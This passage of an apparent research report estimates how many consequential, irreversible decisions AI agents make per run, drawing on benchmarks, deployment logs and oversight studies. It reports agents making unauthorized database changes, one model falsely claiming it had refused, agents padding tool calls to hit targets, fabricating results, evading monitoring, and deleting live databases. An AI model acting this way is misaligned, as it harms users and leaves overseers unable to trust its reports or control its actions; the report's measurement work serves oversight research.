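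The actions a software task requires also depend on the agent's tools. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 105 programming tasks under two conditions. In one, the agents could read and edit code and run commands. In the other, they could also see and operate the program they were repairing. In one task, a game's counter goes from zero to two when the player picks up a single item. An agent with access to the screen can play the game to find the fault, edit the code, and play again to check the repair. An agent without it has to rely on the code and the output of commands.

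Human time is the same in both conditions, but the agent reaches a repair differently. The additional experimentation takes many actions and affects only a disposable copy of the program. If developers give agents more ways to check their work, actions per human hour could rise while consequential decisions per human hour stay the same.

### Counting workflow steps instead of hours

Human time may be the wrong unit for estimating how many decisions an agent makes. A lawyer might spend forty minutes reading a contract and one minute signing it, so the time mostly measures the reading. An agent could do each in one action. Counting workflow steps would give two for both the lawyer and the agent, which would be closer to the number of points at which someone has to choose.

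A common measure of complexity would also make benchmarks easier to compare. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that places agents' activities from different benchmarks on a single scale, and then describes an agent's autonomy by how well it performs as tasks become more complex.

The main weakness of counting steps is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. Filing an expense claim could be one step or twelve. Unless annotators share detailed rules for dividing tasks, they will disagree more about the number of steps than about how long the work takes. Forecasts of what agents will be able to do are also in human hours, so someone would still have to estimate how many steps an hour of work contains.

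OSWorld 2.0's scoring partly solves this problem. Each task has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average, which a program or a model checks against the final state of the computer. The list is the same for every agent, so its length is closer to the task's required length than a count of actions is. Opus 4.7 took about 12 actions per checkpoint, and GPT-5.5 took between five and six. Plotting each task's number of checkpoints against human time would give an exponent unaffected by agents' detours. However, the designers chose the checkpoints for scoring and may have divided some tasks more finely than others.

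All of these measures depend on which work the benchmarks cover. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mapped tasks from 43 benchmarks to occupations in the United States and found that most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. People in these jobs approve spending and sign agreements, so the fields with the least data may have the highest number of consequential decisions per hour of work.

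### A direct test with METR's tasks

For software work, the best test would use the 228 tasks used to estimate the time horizons. Plotting the number of actions in each run against how long the task takes a human would give an exponent based on many task lengths instead of two averages. It would also show whether fixed overhead plus linear growth fits better than a power law.

METR's public repository, which has data on both the original and the enlarged suite, is the natural place to begin. The analysis would have to treat counts from runs that reached a limit as lower bounds. It should also fit successful and failed runs separately, because a failed run can be much shorter or much longer than the task requires.

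The runs in each fit should also come from the same evaluation software. METR switched from its own system to one called Inspect when it enlarged the suite. In a comparison of five models on the original tasks, two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system. METR thinks those models were sensitive to the program that manages their tools and prompts. If that program can change how often an agent succeeds, it can also change how many actions the agent takes, so a slope fitted across both systems could partly reflect the switch.

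## Annotated runs: which actions change things and which decide the outcome

The formula for the count uses s, the share of an agent's actions that change state. Estimating s requires labeling the actions in a run, which researchers have done for customer service and programming. Other researchers have looked for the actions that determine whether a run succeeds. In programming, most of these actions don't change state.

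### State-changing steps in customer service

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the steps in runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop, by whether they change state. Cancelling a booking or issuing a refund changes state, while looking up a reservation does not. State-changing steps made up 14% to 18% of the total. Runs lasted at most 30 turns, so a full-length run would contain about four or five such steps. The paper doesn't give the number per run or break the share down by run length, so it provides a level for s on short tasks but not its exponent.

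The answer key gives some idea of how many changes the tasks require. Cuadron and colleagues found many errors in it and published corrections. In one airline task, the agent should make four changes, cancelling one reservation and making three new bookings. In another, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it, so the agent should look up the details and change nothing. The original key had the agent issue a $150 certificate, against the airline's policy. Whether to give away $150 is a consequential decision, even though an agent that decides correctly changes nothing. This task is also an exception to Cuadron and colleagues' remark that success always requires at least one state-changing action.

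To test whether state-changing steps matter more than others, they compared each run with a successful run on the same task. They took the difference between the two runs' totals for each kind of step and fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of success = α + β₁ × (difference in state-changing steps) + β₂ × (difference in other steps)

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The table shows how much the odds fall with each additional step of difference.

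| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, other | Retail, state-changing | Retail, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

The largest effects are 96% for the airline and 92% for the shop (the paper's abstract swaps these figures). If Claude Sonnet 4 had an 80% chance of success on an airline task, one extra or missing state-changing step would cut it to about 14%, while one extra or missing lookup would cut it only to about 76%.

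Much of this contrast follows from the scoring. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an extra cancellation almost always fails the task, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. The regression also compares only totals, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation instead of the right one still makes the expected number of changes and has a difference of zero.

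An experiment gives better evidence that intervening at state-changing steps helps. When Qwen3-Thinking had to ask the simulated customer to confirm each change before making it, its success rate on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58% to 69%. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each change worked about as well, and the two together raised the rate to 79%. Many of these failures could therefore still be avoided just before the change, which supports counting a decision at that point. Cuadron and colleagues didn't try the same checks before lookups, so the experiment doesn't show that changes are the best place for them.

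### Editing and testing on larger tasks

Programming runs offer a rough test of whether the share of actions that change state falls as tasks get longer. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four benchmarks. A language model labelled the tool calls, separating source code edits from scratch tests the agent wrote for itself and from tests already in the project.

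SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports from open-source projects, and SWE-Bench-Pro has harder tasks that need more lines of code. Gupta and colleagues compare the mix of calls in detail for two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models used a larger share of their calls for editing, and a smaller share for scratch tests, on SWE-Bench-Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. This is evidence against the idea that the share of state-changing calls falls as tasks get longer.

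This evidence is weak because the benchmarks differ in more than length, and because writing a scratch test also changes state, at least by adding a file. If those files count as changes, the rise in editing and the fall in scratch testing could cancel out. The agents also work on a disposable copy of the code, so few if any of their changes are consequential.

In the OSWorld comparison, the number of actions grew more slowly than task length, roughly as length to the power 0.6. For the number of state-changing actions to keep pace with a 48-fold increase in length, their share of all actions would have to rise from 15% to about 70%.

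The share also depends on how many calls an agent makes that the task doesn't need. If a repair takes two edits, they make up 10% of the calls in a 20-call run and 2% in a 100-call run. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to test their ideas by giving them a target, such as 50 or more tool calls. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the target. Shares for short and long tasks are therefore comparable only if the developer uses the same prompt for both.

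Counting edits directly would avoid this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 wrote its whole repair in a single edit in 70% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. If single edits remained common on much larger repairs, the number of changes per run would barely grow, although each change would be bigger. Gupta and colleagues already have the data to check this, because the same collection includes runs on Deep-SWE, a benchmark with substantially larger repairs.

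### Where failed runs first go wrong

If consequential decisions arise at a constant rate, they should be spread evenly through a run. Wang and colleagues, whose study includes the 98-action run in the simulated company, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find where errors began. In 88 of these, the team was answering research questions, and human labellers had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

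In those 88 runs, the fault that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. It came before the labelled decisive step in 37 runs, at that step in 40, and after it in 11. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup result the agent had never obtained.

A median of 0.18 is earlier than would normally result if fatal mistakes were equally likely at every point in the work. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds half the time would make the first fatal mistake in its failed runs at a median of about 0.4. The median would fall to 0.18 only if the agent succeeded in 2% or 3% of its runs, and then about nine in ten failed runs would contain at least two fatal mistakes. Wang and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in 34 of the 95 runs.

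But several features of the study push the median towards the start. Under the protocol, annotators marked the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Agents often carry on long after a fatal mistake, as in the simulated company, and every extra turn makes the mistake look earlier as a fraction of the run. Two-thirds of the 88 runs were also short, with a median of nine steps, and 0.18 of the way through a nine-step run is within the first two steps. In a fifth of the short runs, the manager agent gave its team the wrong task at the start.

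A sample of failures also shows where agents choose badly, which can differ from where they make most of their choices. If an agent faces one difficult choice at the start of a run and ten easy ones later, nearly all of its failures will begin with the first choice. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent repaired an early mistake and succeeded.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well it agreed with people using the same protocol. It placed the origin of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but in only 45% of the longer ones, which matter most for a question about task length. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the faults show where tasks failed, not where agents faced irreversible choices.

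### Restarting runs from the middle

A more direct way to find where a run was lost is to return to different points in it and let the agent try again. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. They define the value V(t) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its situation after step t with the rest of its 100-step budget. At the start, V is the agent's usual success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The loss at step t is

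Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the losses over a failed run add up to the agent's usual success rate. A harmless step leaves V unchanged, and a step that improves the agent's prospects gives a negative loss.

To estimate V, Shen and colleagues rebuild the state of the computer by repeating the recorded commands and checking each result against the original. They give the agent the recorded conversation, let it continue with fresh randomness, and run the task's tests on the result. They start with eight continuations at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that. Where the success rate drops by at least 25 percentage points between two neighbouring tested steps, they test the steps in between until they narrow the drop to a single step. They then increase the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.

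This took an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B. Forcing the agent to try different actions at every turn, as the formal definition of a critical state requires, would take tens of thousands. Shen and colleagues need far fewer because they compare the action the agent took with its average behaviour and accept less precision. However, their method finds only choices that went badly, and misses decisions that the agent nearly always gets right because these cause no drop.

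In one run, an agent repairing a plotting library searched the files at step 6 and focused on the wrong class. Of 32 continuations from before that step, 9 succeeded, but none of the 32 from after it did, although the agent had not yet changed anything.

The step with the largest loss came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent was reading something at that step in 81% of runs and editing in 6%. Reading made up 75% of all steps, so reads were only slightly overrepresented. A weaker agent using Qwen3.5-9B had a similar median of 27%. The early clustering that Wang and colleagues found therefore also appears with a method that doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of the transcript, although this method too covers only failures.

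The decisive step in any single run cannot be located with certainty, mainly because in many runs the chance of success falls gradually. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the loss, so the run must have contained at least three drops. The agent's runs averaged 61 steps, which suggests that about one step in twenty affected the outcome. This is a very rough estimate of decision density in a real agent. Sampling noise could have produced some of the smaller drops, and the count leaves out critical steps that the agent handled well. To estimate a growth exponent, a researcher would need to repeat the procedure on tasks that take humans widely different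 amounts of time and count the drops at each length.

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most, and at about two-thirds of the steps they marked, it didn't fall. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same kind of pages as a human annotator, rarely flagged successful runs, but the chance of success didn't fall at 9 of the 12 steps checked from its answers. The human did somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of 10 steps. These results are a good reason to distrust individual labels in the study by Wang and colleagues, even though the results from restarting runs support their general finding about timing.

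### Early choices and gradual drift

Other evidence suggests that successful and failed runs diverge late. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks in everyday and professional software three times each. It compares runs by the same model on the same task where some succeeded and others failed. This avoids the main weakness of a sample of only failures, because neither the task nor the model can explain the difference in outcome.

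For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs used, then measured how closely each run matched the list. By this measure, successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable up to the halfway point, and a clear difference appeared only 75% of the way through. After an agent called a tool outside the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list as well. Lee concludes that agents fail through gradual, self-reinforcing drift rather than a single early mistake that decides the outcome.

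Lee's measure uses only tool names, and an agent that searches for the wrong class or misunderstands the right file calls the same tools as a successful agent. Most of the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues found were reads, and Lee's measure would usually miss a mistake in a read until it led the agent to use different tools. The two results can therefore both be true, because an agent may adopt a wrong idea early and visibly depart from the successful pattern much later. In both studies, most failures don't come from one sudden mistake.

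Cuadron and colleagues trace failure to steps that change state, which is harder to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' results, which trace it mostly to reads. The difference probably comes from the tasks and the measures. A coding agent can usually rewrite a bad edit, but an agent that cancels a customer's flight may be unable to restore the booking. The regression on τ-bench also records which steps differed in number, but not when the agent formed the idea behind them. If an agent misread the cancellation policy at step 3 and canceled the flight at step 12, only the cancellation would count as a deviation in a state-changing step.

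Critical steps and state-changing steps can increase at different rates as tasks grow longer. A longer programming task might involve the same few early judgments about what is wrong, followed by many more changes based on them. Its state-changing steps would then grow much faster than its critical steps. The early clustering of critical steps in failed runs is evidence against a constant rate for choices that determine success, but it is little evidence about the rate of irreversible choices.

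### Counting from transcripts and from system state

Identifying irreversible or unauthorized changes requires evidence of what happened to the system. AgentRelBench gets this evidence by comparing the database before and after each run. Khurdi ran the benchmark 2,128 times with nine models. On the task where a change needs a board's approval, at least one model in every family tested made unauthorized changes. The table shows four of them.

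| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized changes | Of these, runs in which the agent said it had refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32 | 4 | 1 |

Opus 4.6 completed the task correctly in the other 27 runs. Its damage rate was 16%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 33%. This rate can't be used as an error rate for ordinary work, because Khurdi wrote the tasks to make damage fairly frequent. The smallest model did some damage on seven of the benchmark's 20 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

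No model did damage in every run of any task. A single run of the approval task with Opus 4.6 would show no damage 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. The agent faces the same approval requirement in every run, so the number of consequential decisions per run stays the same while the number of incidents varies. Someone who used incidents to estimate the number of consequential decisions would usually conclude, after one or two runs, that the task contained none.

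Khurdi had expected such false refusals from agents in general and had specified in advance which results would count against this expectation. The other model families mostly made their unauthorized changes openly, so he limited the claim to Llama. People reading transcripts might therefore do well on most models and badly on one, and they couldn't tell which one without checking the data.

Automatic tests of success can miss the same events. AgentRelBench runs on an existing benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, whose own checks for this task test whether the agent reopened the incident and left the status of the gated change alone. The three models that Khurdi held back for the final test produced 20 damaging runs on the approval task. The original checks passed 18 of them because the agent had altered something other than the status. *SABER* (2026), a separate benchmark with the same name as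 the study by Cuadron and colleagues, takes a similar approach to coding agents, judging each run by the agent's actions and the resulting state of the project. It finds that refusing unsafe requests is not enough to make an agent safe.

A transcript can also contain events that no agent caused. In one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter stopped the managing agent in 26 of 58 longer runs. In 25 of these, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the manager for 21 of these 25 failures. An accurate record of a tool call can also mislead readers about its effect. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent intends to replace one function call, but the program that carries out the edit replaces every match.

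Comparing the database before and after a run misses changes that the agent reversed. If an agent deletes a record and restores it, the two copies match, although other people may have been without the record in the meantime. Agents do reverse their own work. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro undid about three times as much of its progress as Opus 4.6 while solving the same share of tasks, so comparing final states would hide more of its changes. It's also impossible to tell from the final database whether 189 reassigned cases came from one decision or many.

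| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's closing statement | Refusals it declares | Changes it denies or leaves out |
| Log of tool calls | Order of actions, including ones later reversed | Effects that differ from the request |
| Test of the task's goal | Whether the requested result is present | Changes anywhere else |
| Database before and after | Lasting changes, whether or not the agent mentioned them | Reversed changes, decisions not to act, effects outside the database |

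A reliable count needs the log of tool calls and a copy of the system's state after each change. The log would show which changes came from the same decision, and the copies would show what each call did. Rebuilding these states after the run is difficult even under good conditions. Shen and colleagues used sealed containers with no network access, and they could reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs they tried because the others printed values that changed each time. In a live system with other users and outside services, the copies would have to be saved during the original run.

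## Deployed agents: how often actions are irreversible and how long runs last

Deployed agents work on live systems, where a mistaken email reaches a real customer. The main published estimate of how often they take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. It then used Claude to classify each call in context, including whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved.

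| Claude's judgment | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |
| The agent has some safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| A person is involved, simplest tasks only | 87% |
| A person is involved, complex tasks only | 67% |

The irreversible share is about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so its rule resembles Khurdi's, which counts a message as irreversible even if the agent can send a correction.

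With a sample this large, chance matters much less than labelling errors. If Claude caught 90% of the irreversible calls but mislabelled one reversible call in 200, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it missed half of the irreversible calls but mislabelled no reversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but it couldn't read its customers' calls because of privacy rules.

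Some of the calls also came from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security evaluations. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its customers' agents ordered went through. Programming accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. If 0.2% of the programming calls were irreversible, the share in everything else would have to be about 1.4% to give the overall figure. The overall share could then rise because agents spread to other kinds of work, even if no task got longer.

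The figures on human involvement are upper limits, because Anthropic's manual check found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved. Nobody was involved in 13% of tool calls on tasks like editing a line of code, compared with 33% on tasks like writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The 33% may not apply to irreversible actions, since people may watch those more closely. If it does, longer tasks will leave more irreversible decisions to the agent alone, even if the number of decisions per run stays the same.

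### Why the share gives no count per run

Anthropic could not reliably group separate API calls into sessions, so the 0.8% figure can't be converted into a number of irreversible actions per run. Eight irreversible actions in a thousand calls would average 0.08 per run if the calls came from a hundred short runs, but four per run if they came from two long ones.

Sampling individual calls also over-represents long workflows, as Anthropic points out. Suppose 100 runs each contain exactly one irreversible action, and 90 of them are 10 calls long while the other 10 are 910 calls long. Irreversible actions then make up 1% of all 10,000 calls. Applying that 1% to each run would give an estimate of 0.1 irreversible actions in a short run and about nine in a long one, which would wrongly suggest that the number grows in proportion to length.

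The share also leaves out irreversible options that agents declined, and it counts a bulk decision once for every call that carries it out.

Claude also rated the complexity of each task, so Anthropic could answer part of the question without linking calls together. It could publish the share of actions that are irreversible at each level of complexity. That share should fall on harder tasks if most runs end in one submission regardless of their length. Complexity is not the same as the time a task would take a human, but a clear fall or rise would help narrow down the growth exponent.

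Records of permission requests are also a poor measure of consequential decisions, since a harmless network request may need permission while deleting a file in the agent's own working folder may not. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of coding agents inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions left the sandbox, the area where an agent can act without asking, and 7 were refused.

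### How long agents work before stopping

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. It measured how long Claude worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this stretch a turn, but this report counts it as a run because control then returns to the user.

The median run lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the longest runs grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly even when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

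After mid-January the longest runs got somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. The length of the longest runs therefore depends on who is using the product as well as what the agent can do.

Two other sources give similar figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their coding agents logged. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a company's private data on Claude Code and times whole sessions, which can contain several runs.

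| Source | Unit timed | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, around January 2026 | One run | 45 seconds | over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | One run | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | One session | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

If the longest runs had kept doubling about every three months, the 99.9th percentile would have reached about three hours by July 2026. Baumann and colleagues found 55 minutes in data from February to September. The developers they studied are not a sample of all Claude Code users, so the comparison can't rule out continued growth elsewhere. But it suggests that the time horizon, which doubled about every four months, is a poor guide to how long people leave agents alone.

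These times are also much shorter than METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but that horizon measures how long the tasks take people. Elapsed time can fall while the number of actions rises, because a newer model may work faster or split the work with sub-agents. Claude Code gave at least one task to a sub-agent in 48% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

Developers and users also decide where runs end. *How are AI agents used?* cites a survey in which 68% of the people deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Agents sometimes stop on their own when a consequential decision arises. Anthropic found that 11% of Claude Code's stops to consult the user were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An agent that always stopped at such decisions would start a new run after each approval, so no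 run would contain more than a few of them, however long the whole job was.

Experienced users remove many of these breaks. New Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. As a user gains experience, the same job can therefore become one long run instead of several short ones, with more decisions per run but no more in total.

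### How many actions agents take between human inputs

Counting tool calls avoids the problem that agents work at different speeds. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compared a total of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from the company's staff in February and August 2025.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken chain of tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 |
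| Human inputs | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The longest chain of calls between human inputs more than doubled in six months, but the total number of calls per transcript probably rose much less. If every chain had been as long as the longest, the total would have risen 43%, from about 61 calls to about 87. Much of the change may come from staff dividing their work into fewer, longer runs.

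The complexity scale can't give a growth exponent because its points don't correspond to fixed amounts of human time. The kinds of task also changed, with building new features rising from 14% to 37% of transcripts and design and planning from 1% to 10%, so the comparison combines the effects of task length and task type.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a broader group, with about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and occasionally to more than 100. Novices' prompts led to about five actions and experts' to about 12, and this difference appeared in every kind of work and every band of task value.

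The same study comes close to counting decisions directly. A classifier listed every "meaningful decision" in a session, labeled each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, compared with eight in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions.

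Anthropic published these shares but not the number of decisions per session. Plotting that number against the number of actions would show how decisions increase in real work, which no other source comes close to showing. The curve would cover more than consequential decisions, because the classifier's list includes choices such as which programming language to use. To isolate the consequential ones, someone would have to pick out the irreversible or high-stakes items from the same lists.

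Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% of these sessions to 21%, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A deployment is more likely than a repair to affect people outside the session, so consequential decisions may have become more common in runs of the same length.

Both of Anthropic's studies of run length cover interactive use, where a user types prompts. According to the June study, non-interactive use is a substantial part of all activity, and it probably includes the longest unattended runs. Anthropic also mentions a project in which Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 350 times as long as the 45-minute runs at the top of the interactive data. Writing a proof doesn't have to change anything outside the agent's own files, so even a run this long could contain almost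 no irreversible choices.

### Logs that could link irreversible actions to run length

No published study appears to have counted irreversible actions in deployed runs of different lengths, but the data to attempt this now exist. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 635,886 sessions of coding agents that ran on GitHub's servers from May 2025 to September 2026. A session begins when a developer assigns a task or sends a follow-up request, so each is a single run. Most of the logs record every tool call with its inputs and result, and the collection includes failed sessions.

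These agents made an average of 45.6 tool calls per run, compared with about nine per prompt in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The difference probably reflects how people use the two kinds of agent, since a developer who hands a task to a server doesn't expect to answer questions often.

Averages per session are harder to compare over time. The totals in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) give about 59 tool calls per session for an earlier release of SWE-chat, and the current release has about 111. But the collection grew from 6,000 sessions to almost 18,000 between the releases and added new developers and agents, so the increase doesn't show that the work itself grew.

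Shell commands (instructions typed at the command line) make up 37% of the calls in the GitHub logs, and an investigator would have to classify each one separately to count the irreversible actions. The share is 47% in *Agents for Everyone* (2026), which analyzed 153 sessions from workshops for people who curate biological data, and over 45% in SWE-chat.

GitHub's own operations make up 3.8% of calls, or about 1.7 per run. They include posting comments, which other people may read at once, and reading issues, which changes nothing. Most other changes stay in a temporary copy of the project that GitHub creates for each session, and reach the shared project only if a developer accepts the agent's pull request (a proposal to merge its changes). This means a person often makes the final decision, and the agent may make few consequential decisions however long the run is.

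The logs also don't record how long the tasks would take a human, so the resulting slope would describe how irreversible actions grow with the total number of actions. Multiplying that slope by the exponent relating actions to human time would give their growth with task length. For example, if irreversible actions grew in proportion to all actions (a slope of 1), and all actions grew as human time to the power 0.6, irreversible actions would also grow as human time to the power 0.6.

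### Access to tools that change things

Agents can only make the changes their tools allow. *How are AI agents used?* covers 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools, which do things like edit files, send emails or click in a browser, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

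Downloads measure how often developers install a package, not how often agents call its tools. The study had download figures for about a fifth of the tool packages, and it counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. For example, a browser package includes tools for reading pages and tools for clicking on them, but an agent may mostly read. Only 36% of published tools were action tools, so the higher figure reflects the popularity of a small number of packages.

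The 65% figure is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8% because most actions by these tools, such as file edits, are reversible, and agents may only rarely take the irreversible ones. Greater access gives agents more irreversible actions they could take, but they don't take them at a fixed rate.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any program, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Nearly all of these downloads (94%) were of tools that can take actions. As general-purpose tools spread, a list of an agent's tools shows less about which irreversible actions it can take.

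Payments are a partial exception because their purpose is clear. The number of packages with tools for making payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payments did not clearly grow faster than other uses. The study also found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually cover less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

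None of these trends over time is direct evidence about the growth exponent. If wider access multiplied the number of consequential decisions by the same factor in short and long runs, the exponent would stay the same.

### What incident reports add

All these counts depend on someone deciding in advance which outside effects are possible. Incident reports from 2026 describe long unattended runs in which agents affected outside systems in ways the task designers had not considered possible. The tool study also cites cases in which deployed agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. It attributes these incidents to tools that let the agents run code, send emails and modify databases.

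A designer who planned for one submission at the end of a task would count one consequential decision in a run like this. That count is a minimum, because the working definition also includes options the agent has a real chance of taking, and an incident proves that at least one agent took an unplanned one. Longer runs may exceed the minimum by more, since an agent has more time to come across a forgotten password or an open connection, but the reports can't establish this.

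Incident reports also can't show how often such opportunities arise, because people write them when harm occurs and somebody notices. If an agent finds the same open connection and leaves it alone, there is usually nothing to report. As with success rates, the number of incidents alone can't separate how many opportunities arose from how often agents chose badly.

Searching a whole collection of runs avoids this problem because it includes the uneventful ones. Baumann and colleagues cite one such search, in which the research group Transluce found agents severely evading monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. A similar search for irreversible options that agents took or declined would give a rate per run.

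Even a strong link between incidents and long runs would be weak evidence of superlinear growth. If unplanned opportunities arose at a constant rate, a ten-hour run would contain sixty times as many as a ten-minute run, so each long run would produce far more incidents. To distinguish this from faster growth, researchers would need the lengths of all unattended runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

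## Projecting counts per run from doubling times

Nobody appears to have published a projection of how many consequential decisions agents will make per run. Mittal comes closest, but he extrapolates success rates to runs of 8 to 100 steps and doesn't count decisions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), an overview of work on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and distinguishes this from METR's horizon, which is measured in human time. Converting one into the other requires several inputs, most of which are taken from other settings or assumed.

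| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in one run | 318 | Measured, for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Share of actions that are irreversible | 0.8% | Borrowed from calls on Anthropic's public API |
| Consequential decisions per irreversible action | 1 | Assumed |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4 months | Borrowed from software tasks |
| Growth exponent for actions | 0.61 | Borrowed from two computer-use benchmarks |
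| Change in the irreversible share as tasks lengthen | None | Assumed |
| Length of the tasks users assign | Grows as fast as the horizon | Assumed |

### The baseline run

Multiplying the first three inputs (318 × 0.008 × 1) gives a baseline of about 2.5 consequential decisions per run on a task that takes a person about 1.6 hours.

The 318 actions and the 0.8% share use different units. Sending an email through a mail tool takes one call, but sending it through an on-screen mail program takes several clicks and keystrokes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, clicks, key combinations and waiting made up 55% of all actions across the models examined. If Opus 4.7 had the same mix, excluding those actions would leave about 142 and lower the baseline to 1.1 decisions.

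The choice of definition matters far more. The table applies four published shares to the same 318 actions.

| What counts | Share of actions | Decisions in the run |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewing agent refuses the action | 0.07% | 0.2 |
| Claude judges the action irreversible | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| The action leaves the sandbox | 7.2% | 23 |
| A rule based on reversibility requires approval | 21.7% | 69 |

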